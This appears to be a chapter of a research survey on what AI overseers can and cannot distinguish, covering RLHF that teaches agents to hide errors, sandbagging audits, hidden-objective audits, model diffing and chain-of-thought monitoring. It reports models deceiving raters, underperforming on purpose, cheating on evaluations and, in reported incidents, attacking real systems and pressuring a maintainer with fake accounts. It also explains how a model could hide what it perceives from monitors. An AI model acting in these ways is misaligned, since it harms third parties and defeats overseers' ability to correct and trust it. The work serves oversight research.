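**New inputs** are a strong test of a trained map. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. This test can't rule out the map in the theorem, which covers every input in advance, but nobody can train such a map from a limited sample. XOR has no new inputs to try. Parasite features survived tests on held-out sentences and sums, so an observer would need inputs of a different kind, perhaps three-digit sums, to have a chance of exposing them.

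**Necessity tests**, such as removing the carry subspace, check whether the model needs the supposed variable. They work well when the map is simple. But an unrestricted map also determines which hidden state counts as "P removed", so anyone who can choose a map that makes the swaps give the desired result can do the same for the removals. Necessity may also be too strict a test for the XOR networks. If two circuits with no neurons in common each suffice, neither is necessary, so an observer who insists on necessity is left with no explanation.

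**Keeping altered states natural** means training the map with an extra penalty that pulls the hidden state produced by each swap towards the average of natural states with the same values for the algorithm's variables. In a synthetic test, a map trained on this penalty alone reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. The maps also transferred better to classes left out of training. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. The researchers warn that it doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. It is also a weak defence against parasite features, because the altered state may be one the model often produces on other inputs.

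### Accepting several explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that different explanations of a network might be like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. This view is reasonable for somebody who wants to predict or control a model within the range of the tests. It is risky outside that range, because two algorithms that agree on every tested input can disagree on an untested one.

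Some apparent alternatives are the same explanation in different coordinates. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify when this happens. They consider blocks, which are groups of numbers that together represent one variable. An observer can rewrite each block in any reversible way and then move the numbers to new positions without breaking any constructive abstraction built on those blocks, as long as the observer keeps track of which numbers belong to which variable. They prove that any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may leave others intact.

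Their counterexample also applies to the invoice network. Suppose we keep c but replace V with a number that is 1 when exactly one of V and c is 1. We lose no information, because we can still work out V from the new number and c. But to set V to 0, we now have to copy the current value of c into the new number, so we can no longer do it by fixing one block at a constant.

In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained a reference network and ten others to compress and reconstruct the same synthetic data, and kept the four of the ten that did so accurately. They edited one concept in the reference network and translated the edit into those four. The normalised errors were at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction. This means that two researchers whose maps differ only inside the blocks needn't decide which map is right. But the theorem can't be used to reconcile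 XOR formulas that use different variables or to detect a parasite feature, because it assumes that the blocks and the abstraction are correct.

Sun and Toneva ask whether two models share an interpretation at a chosen level of detail, without specifying the interpretation or searching for a single algorithm. Their method makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, and measures how well a linear map can turn one model's internal states into another's. If two models share an interpretation, a variant of the first should be about as close to the second as to the first. A score called congruity is near 1 when the method can't distinguish the two families of variants, and near 0 when it always can.

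They checked this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

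Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models use different circuits on sentences such as "John gave the drink to". Congruity averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models. A researcher could therefore study a small Pythia model and apply the findings to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

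This method answers the XOR result well because it compares whole families of implementations, so it doesn't depend on which algorithm somebody picked. But it can't reject a wrong algorithm. If the explanation of the small model is a parasite, it carries over to the large model. Someone also has to decide which parts don't matter for the task before making the variants. An overseer who has only the log would decide that the part of the invoice network that detects the supplier code doesn't matter. Altering that part would produce some variants that leak and some that don't, and the method would treat them all as implementations of the same interpretation.

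## Does harmful behaviour fall among the things an overseer treats as the same?

The invoice model is an invented example, and it leaks exactly where its log doesn't cover. In a real system, the differences an overseer ignores might all be harmless. Finding out requires measurement, and the results so far are mixed.

### Two requests with one code

Some developers want a small program, called a controller, to decide how a language model should respond to each request. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) examines what such a controller can distinguish. The controller chooses whether to ask for clarification, decline, or assist. It reads a few features of the model's internal state and, in the main comparisons, the text of the policy that governs the request, but not the request itself.

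The features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a long list of features and to reconstruct the numbers from that list. Only a few features are active at once. Researchers use these features because many seem to correspond to something a person can name.

Li and Shen's controller learns only whether each selected feature is on or off, so two features give four possible codes. Requests with the same policy and the same code form a class, and the controller has to treat everything in a class alike. Two human raters scored the responses for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality. Li and Shen combined these scores into a loss between 0 (best) and 1. The *information gap* is then

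lowest average loss with the controller's input − lowest average loss with full information.

Both terms assume the best possible decision rule, so only a different input can close the gap.

In SmolLM2, a small open language model, these two requests fell under the same policy and had the same code, with both features off:

| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment, accessible meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
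| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

A controller with full information assists with the first request and declines the second, for an average loss of (0 + 0.100) / 2 = 0.05. A controller that sees only the policy and the code must respond to both requests the same way. Its best option is to decline both, which turns away a legitimate request to avoid helping with a forgery. Its average loss is 0.3125, so the gap between the two controllers is 0.2625.

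Li and Shen picked this pair after they had seen the data. It proves that a harmful and a harmless request can share a class in a real model, but not that this is common. The averages over whole collections are better evidence of that:

| Requests | First autoencoder | Second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 96 from policy areas held out when choosing the features | 0.1166 | 0.1082 |
| 80 from the original collection, including areas used to choose them | 0.0345 | 0.0353 |

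The held-out requests are the fairer test. On them, the lowest achievable average loss with full information is 0.1864, and a gap of 0.1166 raises it by more than 60%. The policy text narrows the two gaps, which were 0.1484 and 0.1334 without it, but not by enough.

Li and Shen also separated the gap from other causes of error in Qwen2.5, another open model. With two features and no policy text, the trained controller's loss was 0.203 above the full-information minimum. Missing information accounted for 0.156 of this, limits on the kind of rule for 0.036, and imperfect training for 0.011. These figures deserve less trust because AI models did the scoring, and automatic and human losses were only weakly correlated (0.379) for SmolLM2, where both were available.

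Two features are very few. With 16, the gaps on the 96 held-out requests fell to 0.0159 and zero, and with 32 both were zero. But 32 on/off features allow more than four billion codes, so nearly every request may have its own code, leaving no class in which two requests could conflict. Li and Shen warn that a zero gap on these requests guarantees nothing about new ones. Two bits would be enough in principle, since three labels can tell the controller which of three responses is best, but the selected features kept the wrong differences between requests.

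The audit doesn't show whether those differences disappeared in the model itself, in the autoencoder, or in the step that reduced each feature to on or off. The loss also mixes harm with ordinary quality. On the safety score alone, the held-out gaps were 0.0521 and 0.0312. These are differences in ratings, not rates of dangerous responses.

### Conflicts that pairs and averages hide

An auditor might look for trouble by taking the requests in a class two at a time and checking whether some response suits both. Li and Shen construct three requests that pass this check and still conflict:

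| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking suits requests 1 and 2, assisting suits 1 and 3, and declining suits 2 and 3, so no response suits all three. Choosing at random doesn't help much. The probability of each response is the expected loss on the one request it doesn't suit, and the three probabilities add up to 1, so at least one request has an expected loss of 1/3 or more.

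With m possible responses, every conflicting group contains a conflicting group of at most m members. With three responses, an auditor can therefore find any conflict by checking all pairs and triples. A class of 96 requests has 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples, which a computer can check easily once somebody has scored every response. Li and Shen also searched for a hidden triple among natural requests. Their best candidate did not replicate with fresh responses, so there is no evidence yet that such triples occur naturally.

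Averages hide conflicts in another way. Let the *regret* of a response be its loss above that of the best response to the same request. For the requests in one class, let κ be the lowest average regret that a shared rule can achieve, and Γ the lowest regret it can guarantee on every request. The rule may choose at random. If β is the share of the rarest request in the class, Li and Shen prove that

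βΓ ≤ κ ≤ Γ.

In the forgery pair, declining has a regret of 0.525 on the legitimate request, and assisting has a regret of 0.7 on the forged one. A controller that declines with probability 4/7 and assists with probability 3/7 has an expected regret of 0.3 on each, and no rule has a lower worst-case expected regret, so Γ = 0.3. When the requests are equally common, κ is 0.2625, close to Γ.

Now suppose only one request in a thousand asks for forged documents. The best rule on average is to assist every time. Its average regret is only 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007, yet it helps with every forgery. Γ is still 0.3, because it doesn't depend on how common each request is. Circuit scores had the same weakness with rare inputs as average regret.

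The left-hand inequality gives some assurance when no request in a class is rare. In a class of ten equally common requests, an average regret of 0.01 means some rule keeps the regret on every request to 0.1 or less. For the forgeries, which are one in a thousand, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.7, which is too high to offer any protection.

Li and Shen also show that Γ equals the largest information gap that any mix of the requests can produce. For this pair, the gap is largest when three in every seven requests are forgeries. Someone who can choose the requests can therefore raise the gap from 0.0007 to 0.3 without changing the model, as the supplier does by printing the code on every invoice.

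### Training on what raters can see

Merged classes do more damage when the overseer's verdicts are also used to train the model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of runs, a program estimates what they value from their choices, and the model is trained to score well on that estimate. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the raters see only a log.

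Let G(s) be the true worth of a run s, and O(s) the log it leaves. A rater who reads the log forms a belief B about which run produced it. The worth that the rater assigns to the run is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), where the sum runs over all possible runs s′.

The right-hand side depends on the run only through its log, so two runs with the same log get the same rating. Given unlimited feedback, ordinary RLHF selects the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, regardless of its average G.

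Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the model by more on average, and the model looks better to them.
- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the model by less on average, but the model's true performance is worse.

They prove that the behaviour that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that each run determines its log, the behaviour that looks best is not actually best, and the behaviour that is actually best does not look best. How good a behaviour looks, minus how good it is, equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the behaviour that looks best than for the one that is actually best, because the first looks better and is worse. The first must therefore have a larger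 average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller average underestimate, which is overjustification.

Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then also install a package called CUDA. The drivers are worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 points if the installation succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts one more point. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

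| What the agent does | True value | Value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure totals 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden one totals −5, but the rater can't distinguish it from stopping early, which is worth 1, so the rater scores it at the average of the two, −2. The rater therefore values hiding errors at (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5, although its true value is (11 − 5) / 2 = 3. RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors, and the rater overestimates the result by 1.5 points on average.

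A more suspicious rater fixes this case. If the rater thinks a silent log is more than 5/6 likely to hide a failure, logging errors openly looks best. But suspicion can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose CUDA succeeds only one time in ten and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should install the drivers and stop, for 1 point, but the rater scores the resulting silent log at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, which is also the rater's score, so training selects a probable failure because it leaves a clear record, a problem called overjustification.

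A learning program that knows exactly how raters interpret logs can do better than ordinary RLHF. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues, such a program found the truly best behaviour three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. In the remaining test, which used the numbers in the table, the program chose behaviour that hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the program can learn only a weighted average of the two cases' values from the raters' choices. Any value for one case is possible if the value for the other offsets it, and some of these combinations reward hiding errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because a similar ambiguity remained in that test.

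These are toy problems with simulated raters whose beliefs are fixed, and an informed rater would be harder to fool. If the rater knew precisely what the agent tends to do and reasoned perfectly, true and apparent value would match on average. The theory also makes a weaker prediction for the invoice model than for the CUDA agent. Copying the details out doesn't make the invoice model's log look any better, so feedback based on the log would neither teach the model to leak nor stop it from leaking.

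Experiments with people are consistent with the theory. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained language models on human-style feedback, then gave people a few minutes per answer to judge whether the models' answers were right. After training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming, although the models had not become much better at the tasks. The raters lacked time rather than a log entry, so they might have caught more errors if they had had longer to check. In 2025, Lang and Forré extended the theory of raters' beliefs and proposed using AI models to represent those beliefs. This would help when the raters' beliefs are unknown, but it can't recover a difference that never affects what the rater sees.

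### Tests and real use

The equivalence evaluators rely on most is between a test and the real situation it imitates. They use the model's behaviour in the test to predict its behaviour in the real situation. If the model can tell the two apart, it could behave well in every test and badly in use.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 transcripts, some from each, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models have more clues when they work as agents. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran an open-source agent in a sealed test environment. The institute reported that the agent identified it by name despite countermeasures, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced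 together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Neither result shows that a model acts on the difference. An incident at the institute in July 2026 bears on that more directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm.

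Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers did not yet know to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, telling it otherwise should have stopped the attacks. AISI replayed the scenario in simulation, and the attack rate did not fall when the instructions stated that the target was a real, unrelated person.

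Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in the replays, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

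The model could express the difference between a real and a simulated victim, but that difference did not determine how it acted. An evaluator who relied on its answers would have classed it with the models that refrain. Simulations are still useful to an overseer, because the model's bad conduct in them can't then be dismissed as play-acting. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

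Every condition in the replay was a simulation, even when the instructions called the target real, and this weakness is hard to avoid. A model that didn't believe the instructions would have attacked just as often. So the unchanged rate doesn't establish that the model would treat a victim it believed to be real the same way, although the original incident shows that it was capable of attacking one.

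Later Claude models attacked less in the replays, and they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training and better recognition of tests would both produce fewer attacks in a test, so an overseer who only counts attacks treats the two explanations as the same, even though they lead to opposite predictions about real use. The trend isn't uniform, since AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this sort in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

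Evaluators, too, can confuse a test with reality. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which included the fourth case.

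The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is the largest piece of evidence that such harm is rare, at least in Anthropic's own tests and training runs. But the scan would miss harm that left no sign of internet access, and Claude might overlook in another Claude model's transcript whatever it would overlook in its own.

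Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, searched directly for research sabotage in four frontier models and found no confirmed case. This is evidence that current models do not commonly conceal such behaviour, since a widespread tendency should have produced at least one clear case. It is weaker evidence against a model that sabotages only when it is confident nobody is testing it.

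Success scores can hide cheating, just as they hid unauthorised changes in the office tasks. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Audits of planted behaviour

In most of these cases nobody knows the full truth about the model, so nobody can say how much an overseer missed. Researchers can get round this by planting a behaviour and asking other people to find it.

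In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model gave answers it expected the automatic scorers used in training to rate highly, including answers that exploited the scorers' known errors. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read replies, didn't find it.

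The result fits the idea that extra access lets an overseer distinguish things it would otherwise treat as the same. From its replies alone, the model was hard to tell from an ordinary chatbot with a few odd habits, such as making unwanted additions to its answers, but its internal features and training documents pointed to a common cause. However, only one team had restricted access, so its failure could also be due to skill or luck. The successful teams had both weights and data, so their success alone doesn't show which of the two an overseer should ask for. They had also been asked to look for something wrong, which made their search more focused than routine monitoring.

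A harder case is *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting it. One team trained several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those but could not do so reliably. Methods that used only the models' answers failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker model well, because its answers matched the weaker model's. Methods that used internal states were more promising but inconsistent.

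Further training was better at recovering the hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an overseer who sees a score jump after training learns that the model can do more than it showed, but not whether it had been holding back.

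## Can an overseer find out which differences it misses?

AISI's sandbagging game included two models that underperformed on purpose and three honest ones. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. More skilled auditors might have done better, but Mahran argues that skill is only part of the problem. The differences an overseer can perceive also limit what her tests can establish, though only in one direction.

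### Why a pass and a failure prove different things

Mahran assumes that the limit on an overseer's verdicts also applies to the model she tests, so the model gives the same reply to any two inputs it can't tell apart.

Suppose an overseer tests models on four invoices, which differ in amount (low or high) and in whether they carry the rare supplier code. She can read only the amount. She sends the model an invoice, the model sends one back, and she accepts any reply that looks to her like the invoice she sent. Mahran calls this the *echo test*.

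| Invoice sent | Reply from a model that reads only the code | Reply from a model that reads only the amount | Reply from a model that reads both and hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, no code | low, no code | low, no code | low, no code |
| low, code | low, code | low, no code | low, no code |
| high, no code | low, no code (fails) | high, no code | high, no code |
| high, code | low, code (fails) | high, no code | high, no code |

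The model that reads only the code can't pass, because it must send the same reply to both invoices that lack the code, and no reply has both a low and a high amount. Changing its replies would only change which invoices it fails on.

The model that reads both facts can compute which invoices look alike to the overseer and give the same reply to every invoice in a group. Its replies are then identical to those of the model that reads only the amount, so no analysis of the replies can tell the two models apart.

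Mahran proves both results in general. If a model merges two inputs and no reply is acceptable for both, the model fails on at least one of them. If the model's partition refines the overseer's, the model can pass every test she can grade, provided each input has an acceptable reply. Passing the echo test on every input therefore proves that the model draws every distinction the overseer draws, but it doesn't show how many more the model draws.

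Safety arguments often need an upper limit on a model's abilities instead, for example that it can't recognise the code. Suppose the overseer learns to read codes and repeats the test. The model that reads both facts could now prove that it recognises the code by passing. If it keeps hiding this, it fails on the two invoices with the code, exactly as the model that reads only the amount does. So a failure proves that a model can't make the distinction only if the model was trying to pass. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated.

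This also matters for testing methods that detect sandbagging. If a method flags every model that fails the original test, it flags the model that reads only the code, even though that model is hiding nothing, and clears the model that is hiding something. A trial with only sandbagging models would not reveal this, so researchers also need models that are weak but not sandbagging for comparison.

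### What the proofs assume

The proofs concern a fixed model without memory, which always gives the same reply to the same input. They don't cover an agent that copies account details with its first approval and never does so again. Mahran treats a random seed as part of the input. If the overseer can't hold the seed fixed, a model that merges two inputs might pass on both by luck. When the model gives a reply acceptable for one input with probability λ, it gives a reply acceptable for the other with probability at most 1 − λ, so the chance of passing both is at most λ(1 − λ), which never exceeds 1/4. If the overseer tries both inputs five times, the chance of passing every time is below one in a thousand.

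The overseer also has to try every input, or at least both members of a pair that the model merges. With 10³⁰ kinds of invoice, she can't try them all, and Mahran doesn't estimate how many tests it would take to find such a pair.

The theory also leaves out limits on computation. It shows that suitable replies exist, but not that a model could compute them. To hide perfectly, a model must also predict correctly how the overseer perceives its replies, and real models may get this wrong, which helps the overseer.

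Copying helps Mahran much less. She counts every route from input to reply as perception, so a language model that can repeat its prompt distinguishes every prompt from every other. Its wrong answers come from a lack of competence, not from failing to tell inputs apart. For such a model, the result showing that coarse perception can be exposed is of little use, while the result showing that a model can hide what it perceives still applies.

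Since the proofs cover only a fixed model, an overseer can get around them by changing the model. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights. Honest models got worse as the noise grew. But when a prompt told models to underperform, noise raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Mahran explains this by assuming that the network depends on fewer of its weights to follow the instruction than to do the task, so noise disrupts the underperformance first. Scores could rise less on hard tasks, where noise may destroy the ability just as quickly.

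### Blind spots in probes and interventions

Equal probe readings from inside the network don't prove that the model treats two inputs alike, because, as Mahran points out, the probe may lose the difference. An overseer with the weights can compare entire hidden states instead, but this rarely establishes sameness. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that in transformers with random weights, two different inputs almost surely lead to different states. The overseer still needs to know whether a difference between states affects anything she cares about, and to find out she must again choose outputs and interventions.

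An overseer cannot list the differences she misses by studying what she perceives. She can know that a one-word log must record many different runs the same way, but to learn that it does so for invoices 110 and 111, she needs a person or tool that can tell them apart, such as the traffic monitor. Certifying that her monitors are good enough would require an observer that can detect finer differences, and certifying that observer would require another.

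Interventions have the same limit. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that judge whether a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, reflects how it reached the answer. Some of these detectors apply a fixed set of interventions, such as rewording or deleting a step, and compute a score from the model's responses alone. They therefore give the same score to any two mechanisms that respond identically to every intervention in the set.

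For example, suppose two models both write that they will reject an invoice because the amount is high and the supplier is unknown. One derives its answer from this reasoning, and the other chose its answer before writing the reasoning. If the detector only rewords the reasoning, both models still reject, so more rewordings or a larger detector won't separate them. Changing "unknown" to "known" could separate them, because the first model should then approve. The theorem resembles Nixon's result for families of controllers, and it explains why swaps that use only sources with V = 1 can't reveal the invoice leak.

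Internal states may also separate such mechanisms. Mohammad and colleagues built a detector that reads these states and tested it on 14,996 reasoning traces from eight model architectures. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines stability, sensitivity and how often the detector gives a verdict, it reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best ordinary detector. But combining four copies of an ordinary detector, identical except for their random seeds, raised its score to 0.71. Random seeds caused over 80% of the changes in detectors' verdicts, so most of the available improvement came from averaging out noise. Internal access could still help separate mechanisms that respond alike, but these scores are weak evidence that it did.

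### When another monitor helps

Mahran proves that adding a monitor to a group increases what the group can distinguish if and only if the new monitor separates a pair that the others together cannot. The company's log and traffic monitor already sort the eight invoices into two rejections, three clean approvals and three approvals with copying. Suppose the company considers two more monitors.

| Added monitor | Pair it newly separates | Classes afterwards |
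|---|---|---|
| A counter that registers only clean approvals | none | 3 |
| A scanner that reads the supplier code | 100 and 101 | 4 |

The counter separates clean approvals from leaks and from rejections, but the two existing monitors together already do this. It would add a distinction to either monitor alone, because the log merges clean approvals with leaks and the traffic monitor merges them with rejections. The scanner separates two rejected invoices, one with the code and one without.

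That distinction hardly matters in itself. The scanner's real advantage, which the criterion leaves out, is that it reads the code before the model acts, so the overseer can stop a leak that the traffic monitor would detect too late.

Asking the same AI judge repeatedly may average out its errors, but it won't reveal differences the judge can't detect. Using several different judges may reveal fewer new differences than their number suggests. Mahran cites a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that frontier models' mistakes become more similar as the models grow more capable. If similar mistakes come from similar partitions, a panel of leading models will miss many of the same differences.

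A monitor is also more useful if the model can't influence it. Suppose the invoice model writes the log but can't touch the traffic monitor, and the overseer checks one against the other. The model can log a rejection as a clean approval without being caught, because the traffic monitor gives the same reading for both. But it can't hide a leak, because the traffic monitor registers the outgoing details, and only an approval with copying is consistent with that reading. In general, if the overseer checks that all the readings are consistent and the model doesn't disturb the other monitors, the model can hide exactly those differences that show up only in the channel it controls.

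### Letting counterexamples split the classes

Program verification has an automatic way to decide which class to split. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, gave this procedure:

1. Merge states into classes. Allow a step from one class to another whenever some state in the one has a step to some state in the other. The merged system then permits everything the real system can do, and perhaps more.
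2. Check the required property in the merged system. If it holds there, it holds in the real system.
3. If it fails, take the run that violates it and try to retrace that run in the real system. If this succeeds, report a real fault.
4. If the run breaks off, split the class where it does so and return to step 2.

Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to check is that the light always returns to red. If we merge green and yellow into "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the merged light could stay at "go" forever, which the real light can't do. When we retrace that run on the real light, we reach yellow and then need another step within "go", which only green has. The method therefore separates green from yellow, and the property holds.

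In step 4, the method always separates the states that the false run can really reach from those that have the next step it needs. If there are finitely many states and violations take the form of a path or a loop, the method eventually proves the property or finds a real fault. Finding the coarsest refinement that works is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues use a faster procedure that may split more than necessary. They applied the method to a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, which two other checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, it found a previously unknown error.

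This procedure splits a class only when a false alarm requires it, so it avoids much of the work of keeping every difference. But it needs the complete system and a stated property. If the company states that account details must never leave, the method can find the leak. If nobody states this, the method will not split "approve". *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) cites several adaptations of the idea to neural networks, but these still need a property.

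### Comparing a model with another model

An overseer who can't say what to look for can still ask what has changed. *Model diffing* does this by comparing two models, often one model before and after further training. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, argue that it can reveal shifts that standard tests miss, because evaluators design those tests for particular abilities or tendencies.

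Kocher and colleagues compare predictions of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, they find the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after the further training. They then identify the tokens that appear most often in these lists. By default, they use the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts.

They tried this on an open copy of the model from the 2025 audit, which had a hidden objective. Its developers had given it 52 false beliefs about what automatic scorers reward and then trained it to conceal them. One belief was that scorers prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate, and "chocolate" was among the top tokens. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs.

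This method has an advantage over testing behaviour because the overseer doesn't have to find the input that triggers the behaviour. For example, training on recipes can raise the score of "chocolate" even in unrelated text. The choice of text still matters. Spanish and multilingual texts raised the scores of colour words, which pointed to a belief about Spanish answers, and mathematics problems exposed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Kocher and colleagues also had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without the list would have to guess what "aluminum" and "decimal" meant. In separate tests, however, such tokens helped an AI auditor identify what a model had been trained on.

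A model with a new design may have no earlier version to compare it with. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a dictionary of features on two models with different architectures at once, reserving some features for each model and sharing the rest. They did not specify which differences to look for, but the method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. Strengthening these features changed the models' answers accordingly.

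In a synthetic test with known differences, reserving features found more of the true differences than the standard method, but also produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a difference does more harm than checking a false alarm. They are right as long as auditors have time to check the alarms. Nobody has a complete list of the differences between real models, so nobody knows what share of them the method misses.

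The cause of a difference can also be unclear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses how to tell whether a feature in a retrained model comes from the retraining. One approach updates the feature dictionary in stages, changing the data and the model separately. Access to internal features may not be decisive. Kempf and colleagues found that an improved method in which language models describe differences in behaviour performed about as well as one that used internal features.

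Every comparison misses what both models share. If last year's invoice model already leaked, comparing it with this year's won't reveal the leak.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A model may detect differences that its overseer misses. According to Mahran, strategic claims about perception are only half testable. If a model falsely claims that it can tell two invoices apart, testing it on both can refute the claim. But a model that falsely claims it can't tell them apart can treat them the same, and no test of its behaviour will refute that claim.

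Honest explanations can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much models' explanations help others predict what the models will do. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the normalized gain is

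(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanations have removed 30% of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. The gain, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer also helped, but the model's own explanations helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. This small, consistent advantage suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

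However, 5–15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated reason was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve, though the numbers were still equal. The gain from explanations was only 6% on moral dilemmas but 43% on diabetes cases, so explanations may help less where an overseer most wants to understand a model's values.

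These are averages from cases where the models had no clear incentive to mislead. The researchers also varied only features listed in their data, usually one or two at a time. A similar test on invoices would never vary the supplier code if the data had no column for it, so an explanation that omitted the code could still get a perfect score.

### What each summary can lose

An overseer may not get to read the model's reasoning in its original form. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access:

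| Level of access | What the overseer sees | What the step to this level can remove or distort |
|---|---|---|
| I | The model's internal computation | – |
| II | The raw reasoning trace | Factors that influenced the answer but that the model did not write down |
| III | A filtered or summarised trace | Doubts, backtracking and self-corrections; a summary may also sound more coherent than the original |
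| IV | An explanation for the user | Details omitted for clarity, policy or persuasion |

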